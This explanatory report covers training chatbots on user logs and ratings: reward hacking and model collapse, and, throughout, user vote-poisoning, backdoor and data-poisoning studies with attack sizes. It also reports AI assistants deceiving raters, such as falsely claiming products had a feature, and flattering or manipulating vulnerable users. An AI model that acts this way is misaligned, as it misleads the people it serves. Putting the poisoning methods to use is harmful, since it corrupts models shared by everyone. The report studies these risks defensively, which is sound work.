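The simplest remedy is to ask for the rating after the user knows the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated version of this in *RLHS*, using a shopping assistant. The assistant knew the features of three products, and a simulated customer had to rely on what it said. Buying a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on the price.

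When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the average score fell below zero, meaning that they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. These results confirm the basic finding of Williams and colleagues with a different task and different training methods.

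Liang and colleagues then showed the raters a simulated outcome before they gave a rating, such as whether the product had the required feature. Satisfaction and the purchase score both rose. The method works because the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed, so exaggeration can't improve the outcome. An online study with real people also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction. But the method is less reliable when the outcome can't be looked up as easily as a product's resolution, because a simulation can't reliably predict, for example, what will happen if someone leaves a marriage.

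Delayed ratings from real users would help only those who come to recognise the harm. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many of these users regretted it immediately, so asking them for a rating the next day could have caught the problem. The researchers found a similar number of cases in which users appeared to act on false beliefs that Claude had supported, such as conspiracy theories. Most of these users still held the beliefs, so they might well have given a thumbs-up even a month later.

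Return visits are an even weaker measure of long-term benefit, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the version that distorted their judgement.

### Informed raters

A third party with access to the agent's records can see that a booking failed. Paid raters are also harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply. The model can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

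Automated judges are cheaper but also miss problems, as the booking filter did. Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored more disempowering replies higher. For bookings, a company can avoid the problem by checking the restaurant's confirmation and penalising any reply that hides a failure. Therapy conversations have no such record to check, and having experts read them means showing a stranger some of the most private things people tell a chatbot.

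### Limits on drift

Companies often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model's replies move too far from those of an earlier version. If β is the strength of the penalty and Δ is the difference in reward between two replies, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives

new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β).

Suppose the earlier model would choose a harmful reply over a safe one only once in 10,000 times, but users' ratings score the harmful reply 1 point higher. With the penalty β at 0.1, the odds of the harmful reply rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the new model chooses it 69% of the time. With β at 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of only 7.4, and the new model chooses it less than 0.1% of the time. The stronger penalty also limits improvement, because the odds of a rare but excellent reply with the same 1-point lead would rise by only 7.4 times too.

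The protection disappears if a company measures each update's drift from the previous release. Five updates with β at 0.5 multiply the odds as much as one update with β at 0.1, since both give e^10. To keep the protection, the company would have to measure drift from a fixed version it trusts. Even then, a penalty only limits the damage from a bad reward. Meta's model trained for Love reactions had such a penalty and still learned to say goodbye for no reason.

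### Monitoring by user group

A company can also look for harm where it is most likely. If it could identify a group in which 20% of conversations were harmful, a random sample of 50 conversations from that group would include no harmful ones only about once in 70,000 times.

General tests of manipulation have improved. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often a model used manipulative tactics in experiments in the United States, Britain and India, and whether people changed their beliefs or decisions about public policy, finance and health. But a model that manipulates only certain users could pass such a test if the participants don't resemble those users.

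In the comments on Williams and colleagues' online summary, a reader suggested running safety tests with each user's saved memory in the context. The research team replied that this would probably be affordable and would catch some but not all of the harmful behaviour.

Choosing which groups of users to check is difficult. Labelling users as addicted or mentally ill would mean processing health data, which European law restricts. The experiment with favourite colours also shows that a model can use a trait nobody thought to check. A company could instead send the same message with many different invented user profiles, as the researchers did with Mateo, and have reviewers read the pairs of replies that differ most. This avoids labelling real people, but it can only find cues that appear in the invented profiles.

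## How users can corrupt the feedback on purpose

A model can learn to exploit the people who rate it, and users can exploit the model too. Every copy shares the same weights, so if the company trains on one user's input, that input can affect the replies everyone gets.

Suppose a hotel owner wants a chatbot to recommend the hotel. The owner could tell the chatbot in many conversations that the hotel has won awards it never won. This hostile text can affect the next version if the company trains on users' corrections or on replies that users talked the model into giving. The owner could also keep asking where to stay in town and give a thumbs-up only when the chatbot names the hotel. These hostile ratings matter if the company trains on votes. A reviewer can look up the awards but can't tell the owner's thumbs-up from a satisfied guest's.

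### Tay and BlenderBot 3

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to imitate the style of a 19-year-old American and learn from its conversations. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages. Many of Tay's worst tweets repeated text that users had told it to repeat, but others, including one denying the Holocaust, did not. Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. It blamed a coordinated attack and said it would bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users.

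Outsiders don't know how much Tay's model changed. A chatbot can repeat a user's words without learning from them, so Tay is weaker evidence of corrupted training than its reputation suggests.

Meta was more cautious with BlenderBot 3, which it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, explain that Meta did not update the model while people used it, but planned to train on the conversations later, in large batches. Within days, Hearing (2022) reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that the chatbot had shown signs of antisemitism and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president. Meta had not yet trained on the public's conversations, so the model can't have learned this behavior from them. The behavior more likely came from the model's earlier training, the web pages it searched or users who provoked it.

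Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported that users had flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) found that paid raters later judged about 1.1% of a sample inappropriate. Around 30% of participants had sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot, but their ratings usually matched the paid raters' judgments. In these hostile conversations, the paid raters approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked and only 36% of those that users had marked as off-topic.

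In tests, Meta also used the hostile conversations to train a smaller version of the model to change the subject where the old one had replied unsafely. The share of safe replies in the most hostile test conversations rose from 64% to over 99%. Hostile text can therefore be useful training material if the company labels it correctly.

### Planting falsehoods with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user with an ordinary account could change what a model tells everyone else. The attacker could only write prompts and vote. The prompts led the model to give a false statement in some replies and a true one in others, and the attacker voted for the false ones. The team simulated the resulting user log, mixed 200 planted ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones, and trained open 7-billion-weight models on the mix, mainly with KTO.

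One target was an invented animal called a wag. When choosing between two statements, the original model picked the one that treated wags as real in 5% of cases. After training, the rate was 51% with one type of attack prompt and 65% with another. Guessing would give 50%, so the 51% result may reflect confusion rather than a new belief.

The attack mostly failed when the researchers asked open questions, such as "What is a wag?" Even when the attacker planted 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, only 16% of the model's answers contained falsehoods. But when the attacker could write the training replies directly instead of only rating replies, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open questions.

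The attacker could teach the model bad habits more easily than facts. After the attacker voted for code that skipped a standard security check, the model skipped it in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. The model could already write both versions, so the votes only had to change which one it tended to write. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

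Adding honest ratings gave little protection, because most of them were about other subjects. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, up from 34% with no planted ratings.

The hotel owner would still face obstacles that the experiment didn't include. If the company trained on a random 1% of rated conversations, the owner would need about 10,000 ratings to get 100 into the training data, and software that removes near-duplicates would discard many of those. The training method matters too. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, the effect on the choice between two statements was only about 11%, although Hillel and colleagues call the two results comparable. They showed that GPT-5 would produce the planted statements when prompted, but they did not train a commercial model.

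Other studies disagree about how many false preferences an attacker needs. *SAFER* (2025) summarises experiments in which adding 0.5% false data, or reversing 0.3% of the existing labels, was enough to manipulate a model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who can only add data may need a large amount of it. It also cites a method that needs few changes because it carefully selects which labels to reverse. An ordinary user can't reverse other people's ratings, but a dishonest contractor with access to the data might be able to.

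### Poisoned documents and user logs

Researchers have studied hostile text mostly in web data. They often test backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights to see how many planted documents would make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

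Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage where companies are more likely to use chats. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly weakened the attack. In a separate pretraining experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor. The team did not test whether backdoors would survive a company's usual post-training.

Later studies of backdoors had mixed results. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 0.1% of the pretraining text to plant a backdoor, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. When the trigger was present, the largest model (4 billion weights) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts. The smallest (0.6 billion) did so on 13%. Ordinary capability tests showed no sign of the backdoor. The attack used about 240 times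 as much planted text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents, but it still had some success when the amount was roughly equal to those 250 documents.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour one brand over another, and found that larger models kept less of this planted preference after fine-tuning on clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million weights or more kept under 15%. The two teams planted different things and trained their models differently, so it's unclear whether larger models are generally more vulnerable.

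The number of planted examples probably matters more than their share in user logs too, since Hillel and colleagues saw a similar pattern with votes. But the figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over, because the author of a web page controls every word that the model learns to predict, while in a chat the model writes the replies. A company that trains only on those replies doesn't teach the model to imitate its users. Imitating users can make a model worse even without attackers. When Meta trained a small BlenderBot on everything users had written, the share of its replies that a reward model rated as good fell from 83% to 79%.

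Companies can also identify who supplied a chat more easily than who posted a public comment, because chats come through the company's own accounts, which it can limit or block. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempts to plant a public comment would reach a training set, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 web pages to place 250 comments, scattered across sites the AI company doesn't run. Chats usually enter training late, though, so there is less clean training afterwards that could weaken a planted behaviour.

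### Detecting dishonest raters

A company can check ratings for dishonesty one at a time or judge each user by all of their ratings. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on a small set of messages that users had labelled safe or unsafe. To check a user, they trained a classifier on other data and counted how often its predictions disagreed with the user's labels. If the two disagreed too often, they discarded everything from that user.

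With only honest users, the final classifier was wrong 4% of the time. When half the users were trolls who reversed most of their labels, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing suspicious labels individually reduced it to 19%, and removing suspicious users as well reduced it to 12%. A perfect filter would have reduced it to 8%.

A calculation shows why it helps to group ratings by user. Suppose the classifier disagrees with 20% of an honest user's ratings and 80% of a dishonest user's, and the company excludes users when the classifier disagrees with more than half of their ratings.

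| Ratings per account | Dishonest accounts excluded | Honest accounts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.6% |

Filtering works only if the classifier is already fairly accurate. Ju and colleagues also tested trolls who submitted only cleverly disguised unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. Against these trolls, none of the filters did better than ordinary training, and most did worse, because the data contained no correct labels for such messages. The hotel owner would have a similar advantage, since few other people ask about hotels in that town.

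The gain was also small on real ratings. When Xu and colleagues applied a user-level filter to BlenderBot 3's ratings, their reward model's accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%.

Companies can also look for groups of accounts that vote alike. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, faces the same problem. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in a simulation that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences such as bot protection. The researchers worked with the site's developers to make such attacks more expensive, for example by requiring users to log in. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested a filter for anomalous votes, but the strongest attacks still moved a model up more than six places.

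Unusual voting can be honest. If an update makes a chatbot worse at Welsh, hundreds of Welsh speakers may click thumbs-down on the same day, and a filter for unusual votes could discard complaints the company needs.

### What other defences cost

Limiting how much each account can contribute forces an attacker to create more accounts, but only if the limit is low. OpenAI capped InstructGPT prompts at 200 per user, and Hillel and colleagues' attacker needed only 200 ratings. A cap of ten ratings would have forced that attacker to use 20 accounts, but it would discard most of what committed honest users contribute and leave less evidence for judging each account.

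Paid raters are more reliable than users but cost more. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on about 23,000 labels from paid raters and another on a much larger set of filtered user ratings. The first was 88.8% accurate and the second 82.0%, though paid raters also labelled the test examples, which probably favoured the first model. A model trained on both sources was 89.2% accurate, so the user ratings added little to the paid labels. Paid raters can be dishonest too, and Souly and colleagues warn that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data.

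A company can also give the old and new versions the same questions and investigate where their answers differ. If it finds a planted behaviour, it can return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain without the suspicious data. But the comparison works only if the questions cover the affected subject, so the company should add questions about subjects that have recently received an unusual number of ratings.

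Waiting before using new data gives a company time to find fake accounts and remove their ratings. But it also means training on older data, which would be a problem for Meta, whose reward model goes out of date quickly, and even more so for Cursor's five-hour cycle. A company could delay only ratings from new accounts, though an attacker could open accounts months in advance.

### The conflict with privacy

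Most of these defences require a company to know which ratings came from the same person. Removing account details before training protects users, but it also makes an attacker's 200 ratings look unrelated. In the table above, this would move the company from the last row to the first, where the filter excludes one honest rating in five.

Some companies, such as Anthropic, unlink rated conversations from the user's ID. A company can check accounts for abuse before doing this, but it will catch only the kinds it already knows how to recognise. If engineers discover months later that the chatbot keeps recommending the same hotel, they may find one suspicious conversation but have no way to find the others from that account.

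Replacing the account name with a random code would keep one person's ratings together, but it would also keep their conversations together, and someone who reads 50 of them may be able to work out who wrote them. A less intrusive option is to store the code with the ratings and topics but not with the full text, and to delete the code after a fixed period. The company could trace an attack until then.

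### Whether it has happened

No large provider seems to have publicly confirmed that users planted a fact or a harmful behavior in a shared model through ratings. Microsoft confirmed a coordinated attack on its chatbot Tay, but the attackers acted through messages rather than ratings. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows that ratings can damage a widely used model, though OpenAI did not attribute the flattery to sabotage.

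The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A successful attack on a narrow subject would be hard to notice, and a company that found one would have reasons to keep quiet, since publishing the details could help others repeat it. Hillel and colleagues say they contacted major providers about the weakness but don't report what the providers replied.

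## Model-written text that returns to training through user logs

Much of the text in user logs comes from chatbots, even when nobody tampers with the logs. Suppose a letting agent types a 30-word request for a description of a flat, and the chatbot writes 200 words. She pastes the description back, adds "Make this sound less like an advert, please" and gets 180 words. Then she pastes in a 190-word description from a rival chatbot, types 12 words asking the first chatbot to combine the two, and gets 210 words.

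The agent typed 50 of the conversation's 1,030 words. But her messages contain 440 words, so software that treats everything in a user's message as human writing would mislabel 89% of those words.

Such conversations are probably common, because help with writing was the most common type of request in WildChat, according to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026). Model text can also reach a later version through the web. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) notes that the web pages used to train GPT-3.5 included text that people had produced with GPT-3.

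### What a new version can inherit

If a company trains a new version to imitate logged replies, the new version learns the old one's habits, including its favourite phrases. It also learns errors that users missed. If the baker in the earlier example had thanked the chatbot for its wrong figure of 480 grams, the log would show a wrong answer followed by thanks. The new version can also learn needless refusals, because many users leave after one without complaining. It could even learn a slight bias towards buying a home over renting, since no single reply would look wrong.

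If the company discards the replies and keeps only the prompts, it still keeps the descriptions the agent pasted into her prompts. Descriptions have less effect in prompts than in replies, because fine-tuning normally teaches a model to predict the reply and not the prompt. But a model tends to copy the style of the text in its context, as Meta found with emojis.

Training on text from rivals' models can make a model misidentify itself. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that a model called Spark introduced itself as ChatGPT. A model may give this answer simply because its training data often contains "I am ChatGPT" after questions about identity, so the answer doesn't prove that Spark's developer copied ChatGPT. *STEMMA* (2026) describes a test for such mistakes that counts a false claim even in a story, if the claim names a real company.

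A similar writing style can be better evidence of copying. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), researchers asked three leading models to guess who had written various texts. All three attributed almost everything from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. One of the three was good at recognising earlier Kimi models, so Kimi's style has probably changed. The paper cites an advisory in which US agencies say that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude. That training was deliberate, but a model trained on user logs could pick up some of a rival model's style by accident if users often paste in the rival's text.

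A model may pass on some traits through text that shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues took a model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The version published in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. If this also happens with chat logs, a company could delete every flattering reply an old version wrote and still pass that version's tendency to flatter on to the new one.

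Nature Asia notes several limits to this result: the traits were simple, the mechanism is unclear, and the examples involved pairs of the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1. A company that builds each version on the same base model may come close to meeting that last condition. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If so, the risk is lower for companies that adjust all the weights. But the effect occurs reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

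### Model collapse in the simplest case

Inheriting a habit from an earlier model once may do little harm, but repeated inheritance is more worrying because each version can lose some of the variety and accuracy that the previous one still had. Researchers call this loss model collapse.

It can happen even to a model that consists of only two numbers, a mean and a variance. Suppose the lengths of wedding toasts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, which gives a variance of 50 squared, or 2,500. A researcher measures 100 real toasts and calculates their mean and variance. The researcher then draws 100 new lengths at random from the bell curve with those values, discards the old lengths, and repeats the calculation on the new ones.

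On average, the variance comes out slightly too small. The calculation uses distances from the mean of the sample, which lies closer to those 100 lengths overall than the true mean does. With *n* lengths, the expected result is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true variance, or 99% here. The next round starts from the smaller value and loses another 1%, so

expected variance after *k* rounds = 2,500 × 0.99^*k*.

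After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 915, or 37% of the original, which gives a standard deviation of 30 words. Unusual toasts become rarer by the largest factor. About one toast in 740 is longer than 350 words at the start, but only about one in three million would be with a standard deviation of 30 and the same mean.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run with the standard correction of dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. Its expected value stays at 2,500 because a few repetitions of the experiment end up with an enormous variance, while nearly all the others end up with very little.

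More data slows the process greatly. With a million lengths in each round, 100 rounds would reduce the expected variance by only about 0.01%.

Suresh and colleagues also calculated how quickly a simple model of word frequencies loses a word. If the word appears *c* times in the original data, its chance of surviving *k* rounds of training is at least 1 − e^(−*c*/*k*). The chance of surviving ten rounds is therefore at least 9.5% for a word that appeared once, 63% for one that appeared ten times, and more than 99.9% for one that appeared 100 times. A rare word, such as a village's own name for a bread roll, is thus much more likely to disappear than a common one such as "bread".

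### The Nature experiment and the reply

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem to wide attention with experiments on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The team fine-tuned the model on a collection of Wikipedia text. For each 64-token block of this text, the model then generated the next 64 tokens. The team trained the next generation of the model on this output and repeated the process through a ninth generation.

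"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about real text. The model fine-tuned on the original text scored 34, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. When later generations trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

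When the team included a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. The team's use of beam search to generate text probably also made the collapse worse. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so the model's output was less varied than its predictions even before any retraining.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on simple children's stories, then had each generation write a new collection of the same size. The error on held-out stories rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

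Keeping old stories also makes the training set larger, so the team also tried a growing set of purely model-written stories. The models still got worse, but more slowly. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tested whether models drift from their starting data, not whether they drift from human writing.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a model that fits a straight-line relationship to data. Let *C* be the expected squared error after one round. If new data replaces old data, each round adds another *C*, so the error after *n* rounds is *nC*. If the old data stays, the batch from round *i* is only 1/*i* of the total. Its random error then shifts the result by only 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total is

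*C* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds 1.645*C*. The table gives the error as a multiple of *C*.

| Rounds | Old data replaced | Replaced by a growing amount of model text | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The same remedy works for the toasts. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves a limit which implies that, if the researcher keeps the old lengths, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, however many rounds follow.

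A bounded error can still matter. In a test with images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the old data preserved major differences such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and model-generated data can be worse than one trained only on real data.

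Much of the disagreement about collapse comes from how researchers define it. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in 28 papers. Some papers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic failure unlikely under realistic conditions. They do expect models to lose some rare kinds of data, but can't say how much.

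### How much human data is enough

In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues ran the experiments closest to chatbot training. They repeatedly fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, starting from about 12,500 instructions and answers. The models collapsed when each round's model-written text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data.

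A company can't train on everything it has ever collected, so the team also trained models on fixed-size samples from the growing pool. The error rose more than it did with the whole pool, but it usually levelled off.

The smallest model was then trained on different mixes of real and model-written examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding model-written ones helped, and the best number to add was around 1,024. With more real examples, adding model-written ones nearly always made the result worse. Real examples alone beat mixed sets ten times as large. A big chatbot company may therefore gain nothing from training on model-written replies about common topics such as recipes, but a few could help where real examples are scarce, such as questions in Faroese.

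Those experiments started with a fixed set of real data. Turgeman and Tirer studied what happens when some new real data arrives in every round but nobody can tell it apart from the model's output. For each round, they multiply the real share of the new batch by the batch's share of all the data so far. The model converges on the truth if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit. Any fixed share of real data, even 1%, meets this condition.

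However, convergence can be very slow. In their model, the estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate only if less than half of each new batch is model-written. Above that, the rate gets worse as the share rises. The letting agent typed about 5% of her conversation. Words in a chat aren't independent samples from a bell curve, but the result suggests that a company would gain a lot from separating her words from the rest.

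### How selection can improve a model or narrow its range

These calculations assume that model text enters training at random. In practice, users keep some replies and reject others, and a company may train only on those they keep. Suppose a chatbot writes three kinds of toasts, and users keep 60% of the sentimental ones, 50% of the funny ones and 40% of the rhyming ones. In each round, the company trains a new version that reproduces the mix of toasts users kept.

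| Rounds | Sentimental | Funny | Rhyming | Share of toasts that users keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 54% |
| 5 | 74% | 24% | 2% | 57% |
| 10 | 88% | 11% | 0.3% | 59% |

The company would see approval rise steadily while rhyming toasts almost disappeared, even though 40% of the people who got one were happy with it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a general version of this result. When a model trains only on samples that people chose, the expected reward reaches its maximum and the variation in reward disappears. Adding real data in each round limits how far the model drifts. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) examines the same loop when people have different preferences, and argues that it need not end in collapse.

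Selection can also teach a model something new if the person or program selecting has information the model lacks. For example, if a model solves a coding problem once in 20 attempts and can't identify the correct attempt itself, running tests can identify it. *Iterative Deployment* describes such an experiment with 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains. Each generation trained on correct plans from earlier ones, and later generations solved more problems, partly because they could combine simple plans into longer ones. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) reports that, in some settings, training on checked model-written data has outperformed training on a full set of human-written data.

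Such gains depend on good checks and new problems. *LoopTool* (2025), which describes a loop for training models to use software tools, reports that accuracy fell significantly without verification. Without new hard examples or corrected labels, performance stopped improving by the second round and declined after the third. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, says that these loops mostly reshape what a model can already do, and that weak criticism may only reinforce superficial patterns.

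Users' checks on model output vary in how much information they add. A programmer who runs the code before keeping it adds information about whether it works, while someone who keeps a toast because it sounds nice adds only a preference. *Iterative Deployment* also warns that users' choices act as a hidden reward, which could clash with safety training.

### What users add to the logs

A log therefore helps a new version most where it contains information the old model couldn't have supplied. For example, the letting agent's request shows what people in her job need, the baker's correction contains a fact about flour, and a failed test shows that a program doesn't work.

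Replies that users merely accepted add much less. Suppose users accept everything, and the company trains the model to imitate all its own recent replies. In the policy gradient formula from the section on Cursor, this is the same as giving every reply a reward of 1:

average of 1 × ∇ log π(reply | prompt) = 0.

The average training update is zero because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, so only the random error of the particular sample changes the weights. This error builds up in model collapse. If users accept good replies more often than bad ones, the accepted replies contain some information, but a correction usually contains more.

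*CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service model that learns from its own live conversations without simply imitating them. An inspection system looks for decisions that went wrong. The model then learns from the predictions it makes after seeing a diagnosis and a verified repair, much as in the hindsight method described earlier. Because the model produces both the failures and the predictions it learns from, its mistakes could reinforce themselves, so the developers added three checks outside the model.

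Even human prompts add less variety if people start to write like chatbots. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that, in science and technology podcasts, 15 of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most strongly showed a credible change in use after its release. Eleven of the 12 clearest changes were increases. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) notes that it is still unclear whether people have absorbed such words into their own language or the rise just reflects their use of AI tools.

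Writing with a chatbot can also change what people say. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. In the same paper, a model asked only to correct the grammar of older essays still changed their meaning significantly.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looked for a similar loss of variety in WildChat. The range of concepts in the conversations narrowed around the release of some new model versions. The researchers call this partial support for the idea that people and models reinforce each other's views. A change in who used the service could also have contributed.

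### Provenance labels and other safeguards

*SynthSentry* (2026) notes that most remedies for model collapse require control of the training loop, knowledge of which model wrote the text, or provenance labels, which record where a piece of text came from. A chatbot company can have all three for its own replies, a major advantage over web pages, because it can record which model version wrote each reply.

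Pasted text is harder to label. The app can record that the user pasted the text, and software can compare it with the chatbot's earlier replies. This would identify the agent's first description but not the one from the rival. Turgeman and Tirer consider it unrealistic to separate human and generated text exactly. *Frontier models need only one text* presents a more optimistic view of detection, but its detectors mistook text from the newest Chinese models for text from Claude or GPT. A company could therefore label text "probably model-written" without naming the model. Even that label is hard to apply to text that a person wrote and a chatbot edited.

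If the logs label which text a model wrote, a company can keep users' messages as prompts without training the new model to imitate the old replies. But in a long conversation, a user's message may make no sense without the reply before it, so the company may have to keep that reply in the context.

Companies can also pay people for new writing as a safeguard, but those people may use language models to produce it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency* cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for a paid summarising task. Companies may need to watch people write, or at least record how the text was produced.

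Keeping old human data also helps, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result implies, but it can conflict with privacy. A company that promises to delete chats after 18 months can't keep them as a permanent reference, so it needs other human text. Companies can also start each version from the same base model instead of from the previous version. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) does this, and trains each version on all the verified data collected so far.

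A company can test for variety by giving each version the same prompts many times and counting the different kinds of reply. It should compare the results with a fixed standard, such as a set of human writing, rather than only with the previous version, because losing 1% of variety in each monthly release adds up to a 21% loss after two years.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that average scores can miss these losses because rare cases barely affect the average. Detecting changes in rare cases also takes large samples. If rhyming toasts fell from 1% to 0.5% of replies, the company would need more than 2,000 toasts from each version to be reasonably confident that the change wasn't due to chance.
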